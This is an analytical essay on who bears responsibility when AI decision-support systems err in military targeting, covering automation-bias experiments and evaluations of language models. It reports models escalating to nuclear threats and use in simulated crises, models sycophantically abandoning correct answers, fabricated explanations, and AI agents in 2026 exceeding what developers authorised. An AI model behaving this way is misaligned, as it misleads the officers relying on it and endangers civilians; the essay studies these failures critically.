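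An organisation that requires a human signature to avoid a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame, can create a crumple zone, where the wrong person is blamed. Simpson notices this temptation in the case of the operator holding down the button. The armed forces could use her to avoid legal liability, which he calls exploitative because she lacked the time and information to make a real decision.

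### Good advice that nobody can explain

Opacity is hardest to deal with when the advice may be better than the commander's own judgement. Simpson's example is from the second game of a 2016 match in the board game Go between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Commentators later judged that the move had won the game. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance".

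Military software might advise a commander to send a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry. It may have calculated that there are almost no enemy infantry nearby and that speed will secure a bridge, but the commander can't see this reasoning. Following the advice puts the crew in what looks like unusual danger, while rejecting it may lose the advantage for which her army bought the system. The software's record in exercises is only a partial guide, because a real enemy adapts.

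Simpson concludes that a commander who uses an authorised system as instructed is not to blame for the consequences, even when its advice is unsurprising, and that she cannot claim praise for them either. He thinks she has a duty to follow the system's advice if the armed forces know that it gives better results.

That goes too far, partly because a system that is reliable overall may be much less reliable when its advice is surprising. Suppose 950 of 1,000 recommendations are good and 50 are bad. If 100 of the 1,000 surprise experienced officers, and 40 of those 100 are bad, then the system is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when it surprises them. The institution could measure this second figure and give it to the commander, who can't distinguish a brilliant recommendation from a bad one without it.

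Even when the software's reasoning is hidden, the commander can judge some parts of a recommendation herself. She may not know why it recommends putting a tank in the town, but she can see that people live there. Simpson's argument is more convincing about whether a manoeuvre will work than about whether it is lawful. Under his argument, she must also confirm that the system suits the situation, which may be difficult in a war unlike the exercises.

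### Options the commander never sees

A commander may fully understand a recommendation and still not know what the software left out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that filters out the alternatives and shows the commander only a single "best" target. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

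The distinction is less clear if automation bias includes errors of omission, such as looking only at the marked boxes. But a commander who receives one target and cannot access the footage does not make this kind of error, because she has nothing to check.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted higher-confidence matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the video and recognised the man's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof. The analyst recovered from the error because he had a second source and could still access the video.

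Human staffs also discard options before a commander sees them, but she can ask a staff officer what he rejected and why. A program may keep no such list. The commander formally meets both conditions for blame, since she understood the proposed strike and was free to refuse it, but she could choose only between that strike and no strike. Whether she should have asked for alternatives depends on whether she knew the system was removing them. Talbert mainly blames institutions that reward speed, and wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations or other targets.

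### Developers, integrators and users

Somebody also decided which warnings and options would appear on the screen. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) draw attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They translate between developers, who often know little about military affairs, and users, who often know little about software. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

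The article uses Japanese codes in the Second World War as an example of the problem. Japanese forces kept using the same codeword for Midway, so the Americans sent a false message about a water shortage there and waited for the codeword to appear in a Japanese report of the shortage. Müller and colleagues attribute the failure to poor integration, and in particular to users who had not learned to vary their codewords, a mistake that even sound mathematics would not have protected them from.

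Integrators may lack control too. A minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, so making them responsible is fair only if they also have the authority to object. Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, where failure is especially hard to establish because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. A strike on the wrong building is easier to recognise as a mistake, but it can happen for the same reason, such as users not seeing a warning that a developer wrote down.

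In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) questions whether the human and machine contributions can be separated at all. She uses the term "distributed agency" for a capacity to decide and act that arises from the interaction between people and AI systems. Some arrangements leave people more room to decide than others, and a human in the loop may have no real influence. Many people and connected systems may shape a decision before it reaches that person.

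"Agency" here covers anything that takes part in a process, so it is broader than in "moral agent", but Bode notes that international law must still be addressed to humans. Her account helps investigators find where people lost the ability to decide, but not whom to blame for that.

### One operator's approval

Suppose an operator on a night shift has one minute to consider a recommended strike. The screen shows one building and a confidence score, with no reasons and no way to see the footage. She approves the strike, and it kills a family. The developer had warned that the model was unreliable on night imagery, but the integrator left the warning off the screen, and headquarters authorised the system for night use without testing it. The accounts would judge the case roughly as follows:

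| Account | The operator | The others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthias | Not to blame, because she lacked knowledge and control | The developer gave warning, so the question passes to headquarters; if nobody could have foreseen the error, there would be a gap |
| Sparrow | Doubtful that she is responsible, because she relied on the software's judgement | Those who used the system despite its known limits take on the responsibility |
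| Nalin and Tripodi | Acted in good faith | The chain of command answers for the choice if it had a more suitable system |
| Simpson | Free of blame if she followed the instructions for use | Headquarters is responsible, and probably blameworthy because it did no testing |
| Elish | Likely to take the blame for a failure she barely controlled | An inquiry should look beyond her to the whole system |
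| Talbert | Present, but given nothing to choose between | The institution let the software remove the alternatives |
| Müller and colleagues | "User error" would be an incomplete finding | The inquiry must include the integrator, and ask whether he had the authority to insist on the warning |
| Bode | In the loop, but perhaps only in name | The inquiry should trace where people lost the ability to decide |

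Under all of these accounts, the inquiry would have to look beyond the operator. The accounts would differ more if headquarters had tested the system thoroughly and found it safer for civilians than the old procedure, and the family had still been killed. Matthias might then see a responsibility gap, and Simpson a tragedy for which nobody was to blame. If the operator had been able to open the footage and had ten minutes to spare, most of the excuses in the middle column would no longer apply.

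## What tests show about the systems' abilities and limits

How often the model makes mistakes partly determines whether headquarters was wrong to authorise it for night use and whether the operator was wrong to trust it. But even if the supplier had truthfully reported that the model was 95% accurate in tests, the operator wouldn't know how far to trust the recommendation on her screen, because a system can be 95% accurate overall while most of its alerts are wrong.

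### What 95% accuracy can mean

A hypothetical system searches phone and movement records for combatants in a district of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are combatants. It flags 90% of the combatants and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combatants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

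The system classifies 94,950 people correctly, which is 95% of them. But only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. (A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.)

In this example, the system flags 5% of non-combatants, which is its false-positive rate, but 85% of its flags are wrong. An officer who hears that the system has "5% false positives" may conclude that 95% of its flags are correct, when only 15% are. So when journalists report an error rate of about 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants, readers need to know whether that is a share of non-combatants, of flags, or of something else.

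The share of flags that are correct depends on the proportion of combatants in the group (p), the proportion of combatants the system flags (h), and the false-positive rate (f).

Share of flags that are right = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Only h, the share of combatants flagged, and f, the share of non-combatants flagged, describe the system itself. If the army uses the same system on 1,000 people around a fortified position, half of them combatants, it flags 450 combatants and 25 others, so 95% of its flags are right. Officers who learned to trust its flags there would be badly wrong to trust them equally in the district.

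A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If such a check had the same two rates and examined the 5,850 people already flagged, it would keep 810 combatants and about 248 others on the list, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. A second system that relied on the same phone records might repeat most of the first system's mistakes and improve the list very little.

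### Testing image classifiers and forecasts

The rates h and f also change with the conditions. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a framework published by CSET, advises commanders to ask what a decision-support system is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and how people and the system perform together. Laboratory studies of operators are the best source on the third question, but tests of the software alone can answer much of the first two.

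Image classifiers are comparatively easy to test, because a building in a photograph either was flooded or wasn't. Probasco and colleagues illustrate how a change of setting can affect them. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston wouldn't necessarily work in Orenburg in Russia or Liers in Germany, where the landscape is very different. They don't measure the drop in performance. An army would have to measure it separately for each kind of terrain, season and sensor, and tell operators the results, since an average could hide the one setting where the model fails.

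Operators do not always notice when a model gets worse. War also distorts the data in ways that earlier tests may miss. If one unit's sensor floods the system with reports while another unit has lost its radio link, people and software may rely too heavily on the first unit. Some enemies are also better than others at hiding or at planting false information.

Forecasts are harder to test than image labels. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because engineers understand the physics and can check the prediction in trials. A program that predicts uprisings may have millions of social media posts to learn from, but at most a few hundred uprisings. Probasco and colleagues report that analysts have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics, though armed forces still use such models to structure decisions and challenge assumptions.

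A short record of success is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A forecasting program that is right three times in four has about a 6% chance of getting ten forecasts in a row right. If a ministry tested 18 such programs on ten forecasts each, it should expect about one to get all ten right, and might well buy that program because of its record.

Some uncertainty will remain however good the data are. After thousands of tosses, an observer can be almost sure that a coin is fair and still not know how the next toss will land. Similarly, a well-calibrated forecast of an enemy commander's next move may have to put the odds close to 50-50. Such a forecast is accurate but not much help to a planner who has to choose.

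Testers also need to agree on what counts as a correct answer. Renic points out that success in war has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. He thinks capable software would surely have predicted a quick NATO victory in Libya in 2011. That prediction would have been right about the fighting but of little use to a government that cared what happened to Libya afterwards.

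### Fabrication, confidence and agreement in language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can write anything, including a report of an event that never happened. To measure how often this happens, testers have to count wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of OpenAI's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest. An intelligence officer would be much safer with the newer model, even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

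A model's stated confidence could warn the officer about the remaining errors if it matched the model's accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models very hard academic questions and asking how sure they were of each answer. The first models tested got few of the questions right, and their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The questions were chosen to be too hard for the models of the time, and the figures are now out of date because later models answer far more questions correctly. The results still show that a confidence score can be very misleading if it hasn't been checked against the model's accuracy.

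Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to fit the objection in 58% of cases. Most of these changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in about 15% of cases a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A colonel who tells a model he is sure that a building is an arms store may therefore get agreement that is no further evidence that he is right.

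Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable remedy. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models make up justifications that fit what the user expects and don't reflect how the model reached its recommendation. They cite research in which these explanations made people more likely to accept bad recommendations. They also advise against giving a tool built for one kind of user to another. A trained intelligence officer may spot what is missing from a model's summary of field reports, but a senior commander who hasn't followed the reports probably won't.

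Models can complete some long tasks, but not reliably. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% or 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In late 2025 its estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly five hours at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models manage longer tasks, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, so neither number transfers to a command post. The gap between them is more relevant here, because a demonstration of a five-hour task may show something the model does only half the time. Even 80% is low for military work. If a plan has five steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole plan right only about a third of the time.

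### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also tested what language models recommend when there is no agreed right answer. It put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In 76 of the scenarios, the model faced a crisis and had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that markets a chatbot for classified government data, varied the country that the model was advising. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

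Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers in these crises were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. The models escalated most when advising North Korea (31%) and least when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states have a policy of threatening nuclear use early.

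The benchmark's clearest result for decision support is that models often answered the same question differently. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once therefore can't tell whether she got the model's usual advice or an outlier. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes the models choose their words partly at random. A supplier could turn the setting down, but the model would then repeat the same answer without being any more likely to be right. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

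In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

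At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The models never chose any of the eight concession options. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
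| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was mostly restrained and lost all four games against other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne admits that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have concluded that the model was cautious.

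The last column of the table is misleading on its own because, in a small share of cases, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of this rule. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 had "proved willing" to go that far. The criticism is fair, although GPT-5.2 had itself chosen a final nuclear warning on one of those turns and an expanded nuclear campaign on the other.

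The scoring is a bigger problem because it rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win would therefore tend to escalate, whatever it might advise a real government. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk.

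A small experiment in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) suggests how much the set-up matters. Models played two nuclear states with a border dispute, set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and say they can't tell whether the goals or the freely written moves account for the difference from Payne's results.

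This result is less reassuring for decision support than it may seem, because commanders give their staffs objectives and would normally give a planning tool one too. If an explicit objective is what makes a model escalate, then military use is where to expect escalation.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence of how a nuclear crisis would unfold. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game without people provides data only on the models. They suspect that the models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy mostly concerns threats and resolve, and because governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

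They are right that Payne's 95% is not a real-world probability. Twenty-one games would be too few to estimate one, even if human leaders had played them. But an army considering buying a language model needs data on models. *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that people already use such models to advise strategists. For that purpose, it is useful to know that a model's advice can change with a deadline, an objective or the name of a country.

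Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so we can't say whether a rate of 8% or 23% is too high or too low. Payne cites an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models in that wargame are now old, and nobody can check a recommendation to threaten nuclear war the way they could check whether a building was flooded. A buyer can at least test the system it intends to use, with its actual instructions and documents, by repeating each question and changing details that shouldn't affect the answer.

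### Moral reasoning and moral agency

Some researchers test models by asking them directly about right and wrong. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the New York Times column "The Ethicist" with the columnist's own. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, who may have been responding partly to a fluent and considerate style.

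Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) varied the wording of questions instead, in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. They found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so the advice could reverse depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. The models also preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. A military lawyer who asked such a model "Should we strike?" and then "Should we hold fire?" might get "no" both times. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better.

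The crisis simulations offer some evidence on newer models. GPT-5.2 wrote repeatedly about sparing population centres and hitting only military targets, even on the turn when it ordered multiple nuclear strikes. Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the other side's cities. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of written answers and found that a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An adviser should know its government's policy, so mentioning it is good staff work. But the model would have given different reasons if the researchers had named another country, so its answer is poor evidence of any commitment of its own.

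Better answers wouldn't settle whether a language model is a moral agent either. A manual on the law of war contains many correct moral judgements but has no duties. A language model does far more than a manual, because it can apply the rules to a case nobody has described before. But Erskine's threshold for moral agency requires it to act on reasons of its own, and a test can't distinguish that from having learned what a good answer looks like. Inconsistent answers don't rule out moral agency, since the wording of a question sways people too.

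A system's behavior when nobody has asked it a moral question would be more relevant evidence. A tester might check whether the system follows a principle that makes its task harder, and whether it still does so when the role and the wording change. On a functional account such as List's, consistent behavior of this kind would be some evidence. It would not meet Erskine's requirement that the principle be the system's own rather than its developers'.

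In 2026, some AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) did things their developers had not authorised. Such unpredictability isn't evidence of moral choice. But a commander who gives such an agent access to a military network can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen that it would exceed its orders, even if nobody could have predicted how.

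## Laboratory experiments on relying on automated advice

Testing software shows how often its advice is wrong, but not how often people act on the wrong advice. Psychologists have studied how people respond to automated advice since the early 1990s, at first with pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation of an engine fire by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same mistake.

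### The NASA experiments

Mosier went on to study such errors for several years with the psychologist Linda Skitka. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

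Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The bottom right-hand figures are calculated from the totals.

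| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

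The aid still improved the students' overall score, because it prevented about eleven mistakes and caused about six. It was therefore worth having if every mistake was equally bad. If each mistake it caused did twice as much harm as each one it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested professional pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits. The pilots tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that had never appeared. An analyst may likewise sincerely tell an inquiry that she saw a launcher on a second video feed when there was none, so a log of what she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

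### Wrong advice to experts

Newer experiments show that expertise reduces these errors without preventing them. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Eleven were about healthcare and five about national security. In two of the healthcare studies, doctors interpreted heart traces (Bond and colleagues, 2018) or mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), sometimes with a wrong automated reading.

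| Doctors | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart traces: cardiology fellows | 85% | 42% |
| Heart traces: other physicians | 86% | 27% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These studies were small, with 30 physicians and 27 radiologists, but the drops were very large. Experience helped with only some kinds of error. The less experienced radiologists accepted more false alarms, but all three experience groups were about equally likely to miss something the software had missed. In Mosier's research, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

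Not every study in the review found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to use an algorithm's scores in decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants were more inclined to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch-sounding one. They used the algorithm selectively, to support what they already believed. An officer who suspects a particular neighbourhood could do the same, accepting the software's nominations there and questioning them elsewhere, and his overall acceptance rate might still look reasonable.

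### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka favors the explanation that people save effort by treating the aid's message as a substitute for looking. She tested it by asking 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and each time the experimenters stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average the students showed no preference for the computer, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students did much the same with a story about an overheating car. The bias disappeared when people had both pieces of information in front of them, so the students in the earlier flight experiment had probably not looked at the gauges before they acted.

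Overtrust, another possible explanation, fits the flight experiment badly. The students who used the aid thought it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues (2021) likewise rated advice labelled as coming from AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. So asking officers whether they trust a system may reveal little about whether they check it.

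In the flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). This resembles Cummings's moral buffer. But the result comes from 39 people who filled in the questionnaire after the flights, and they were responsible only for monitoring instruments, so it can't show that an interface makes anyone feel less responsible for a death.

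People sometimes look at the evidence and still defer to the machine. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment in favour of the software's. This improved the estimate in 29 cases, but in the other 38 it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to cooperate with a partner in a game played for money. Among those who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert made no significant difference.

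Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias "weak" when people don't consult the contrary evidence and "strong" when they consult it and still defer to the system. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. They object to the strong form because the person stops judging the case and relies on the system's general record. They accept that deference can be rational if a system is much better than people at a task that people cannot verify. But a human in the loop is there to consider the particular case, and knowing that the system is usually right doesn't address evidence that a particular building is a clinic.

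This seems correct for lethal decisions, though a blanket rule against deference would have prevented the pathologists' 29 improvements as well as their 38 mistakes. They needed a way to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The third explanation is divided attention. Skitka's students had to keep moving the joystick while they watched the gauges, so they may have been too busy to check. However, Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice is hard to verify. They associate the bias with mental effort in general, and checking can take a lot of effort.

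Experiments that make people busier have had mixed results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested medical students on simulated prescriptions and found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the rate of bias. In Rosbach's study, pathologists under time pressure didn't defer to wrong advice more often, but when they did defer, their estimates were further off. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people with less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, though the effect was weaker on a spatial reasoning task.

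The three explanations probably apply to different situations, and which one applies matters for blame. If an analyst had time to open the footage and didn't, she was careless. If she opened it, saw a clinic, and approved the strike because she followed the software's assessment instead of her own, she gave up a judgement that was hers to make. If she had only twenty seconds, Jovchevski and colleagues would not count this as automation bias, because her workload was unreasonable, and the question of blame would shift to whoever set that workload.

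The effort of checking is likely to matter even more with language models. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that AI errors now often look plausible rather than obviously wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants had to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, with the source tables in view. An officer who receives a model's summary of 200 field reports has a much harder job, because she might have to read all 200 to find one invented sentence.

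### Why a reliable aid can make people less careful

Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to mean that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison may support a narrower conclusion, because the aids differed in consistency as well as accuracy. A consistently mediocre aid might also lead people to stop checking.

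The likely reason is that people learn whether checking is worth the trouble. Suppose an analyst reviews 40 nominations a day. If one in ten is wrong, careful checking turns up about four mistakes a day, and she has a reason to continue. If one in a thousand is wrong, it turns up about one every 25 working days. Nearly all her checks will seem like wasted effort, and she may well have stopped checking by the time a mistake appears.

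Kahn and colleagues' study of automation bias for CSET includes an everyday example, a 2016 email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, about testing the company's driver-assistance software. He wrote that the system performed so well that he became absorbed in emails and calls and drove past his exits. He knew that this was "not a recommended use".

People can become less careful with a reliable aid and still make fewer mistakes, so this is not a reason to prefer a bad one. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved accuracy on a difficult task by 0.63 standard deviations compared with no aid, while an unreliable one gave no significant improvement. Suppose an erratic aid is wrong 20 times in 100 and its wary users catch 16 of the errors, so four get through. If a steady aid is wrong once in 100 and its relaxed users catch only a tenth of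 its errors, an average of 0.9 errors per 100 get through.

If conditions change in winter so that the steady aid is wrong 20 times in 100, and its users still catch only a tenth of the errors, 18 errors get through, more than four times as many as with the erratic aid. The users have no experience of its failures to warn them. An army that buys a very accurate system therefore needs another way to detect a fall in accuracy, such as regularly comparing a random sample of labels with an independent source.

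Duan and colleagues (2024) found that people who have learned to trust one AI system tend to trust others too, although they don't usually assume that one person is reliable because another was. Kahn and colleagues report a similar effect among drivers, whose experience with a capable automated car set their starting level of trust in less capable ones. A military unit that has used one recognition model successfully for a year may therefore be least careful when the replacement arrives.

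### Accountability, training and reminders

Those who wanted to off-load responsibility made more errors, and holding people responsible can reduce errors, depending on what they have to answer for. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of both kinds if they knew in advance that they would be accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for their joystick tracking didn't help. People seem to have put their effort into whatever they expected to be judged on. If so, an army that assesses analysts by how many targets they nominate should expect them to concentrate on increasing that number.

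The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments.

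*Check the box!*, by Kupfer and colleagues, tested two messages on people using hiring software. Telling people that the system could make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. An army might show its users either message, and Erskine's proposed reminders of the user's responsibility are close to the second. However, the experiment did not involve decisions about whether to kill someone.

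Training has done better than reminders. Skitka's second flight experiment had 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. One group learned about automation bias and the two errors it causes. That group followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, against 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, a drop of about a third, or roughly 0.75 standard deviations. But the training did not reduce errors of omission, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published version. People can decide to check every instruction, but when the aid misses a problem, it gives no instruction to prompt a check. This suggests that people using a targeting system could learn to question the yellow boxes more easily than to search the rest of the image.

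Several simpler measures failed in the same experiment. Telling students that they *must* verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Adding a co-pilot didn't help either, though the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

Trainers can also let people see the system fail. *Check the box!* cites earlier experiments in which users who met system errors in an initial training session checked the system more carefully afterwards. But the number and timing of these errors matter. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from relying on it but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. An army that filled a training course with spectacular failures could produce officers who ignored good warnings about civilians.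 A better course would plant errors where the system really makes them, at about the rate people will meet in the field, and would also show the system's successes.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Telling people how confident a system is in each answer should help them decide which answers to check. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that automation bias tends to be worse when users don't get this information for each case, or when the aid recommends an action instead of only supplying analysis. But Tatasciore and Loft (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust didn't improve their ability to catch wrong recommendations.

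Explanations have mostly failed to help people judge when to rely on automated advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the software was right but tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations increased unwarranted trust. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds and found that none significantly improved people's ability to spot bad advice. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations added to mental load, while Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that very simple ones left people most vulnerable to bad advice.

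Even an honest account of a system's failures can lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants trusted the aid more when the researchers also explained why it might make errors. An explanation can make a failure seem understood and therefore under control. A user needs to know whether the cause of the failure is present in the case she is looking at.

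### Judging first and slowing people down

Seeing the advice first influences how people look at the evidence. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that participants who received an AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Asking people to judge first avoids this but has drawbacks. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who saw the AI's reading first were more accurate overall, though wrong readings also misled them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own view when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed with them, they tended to trust it too much later.

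Whether people should see the software's advice before or after making their own judgment depends on which error is worse. A hospital screening thousands of scans might show the software's reading first and accept some misleading advice in return for better overall accuracy. For a strike on a building that may contain civilians, an army has good reason to ask the analyst to record what she sees before the software's label appears.

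 Her record would also show an inquiry whether she had looked for herself or simply agreed.

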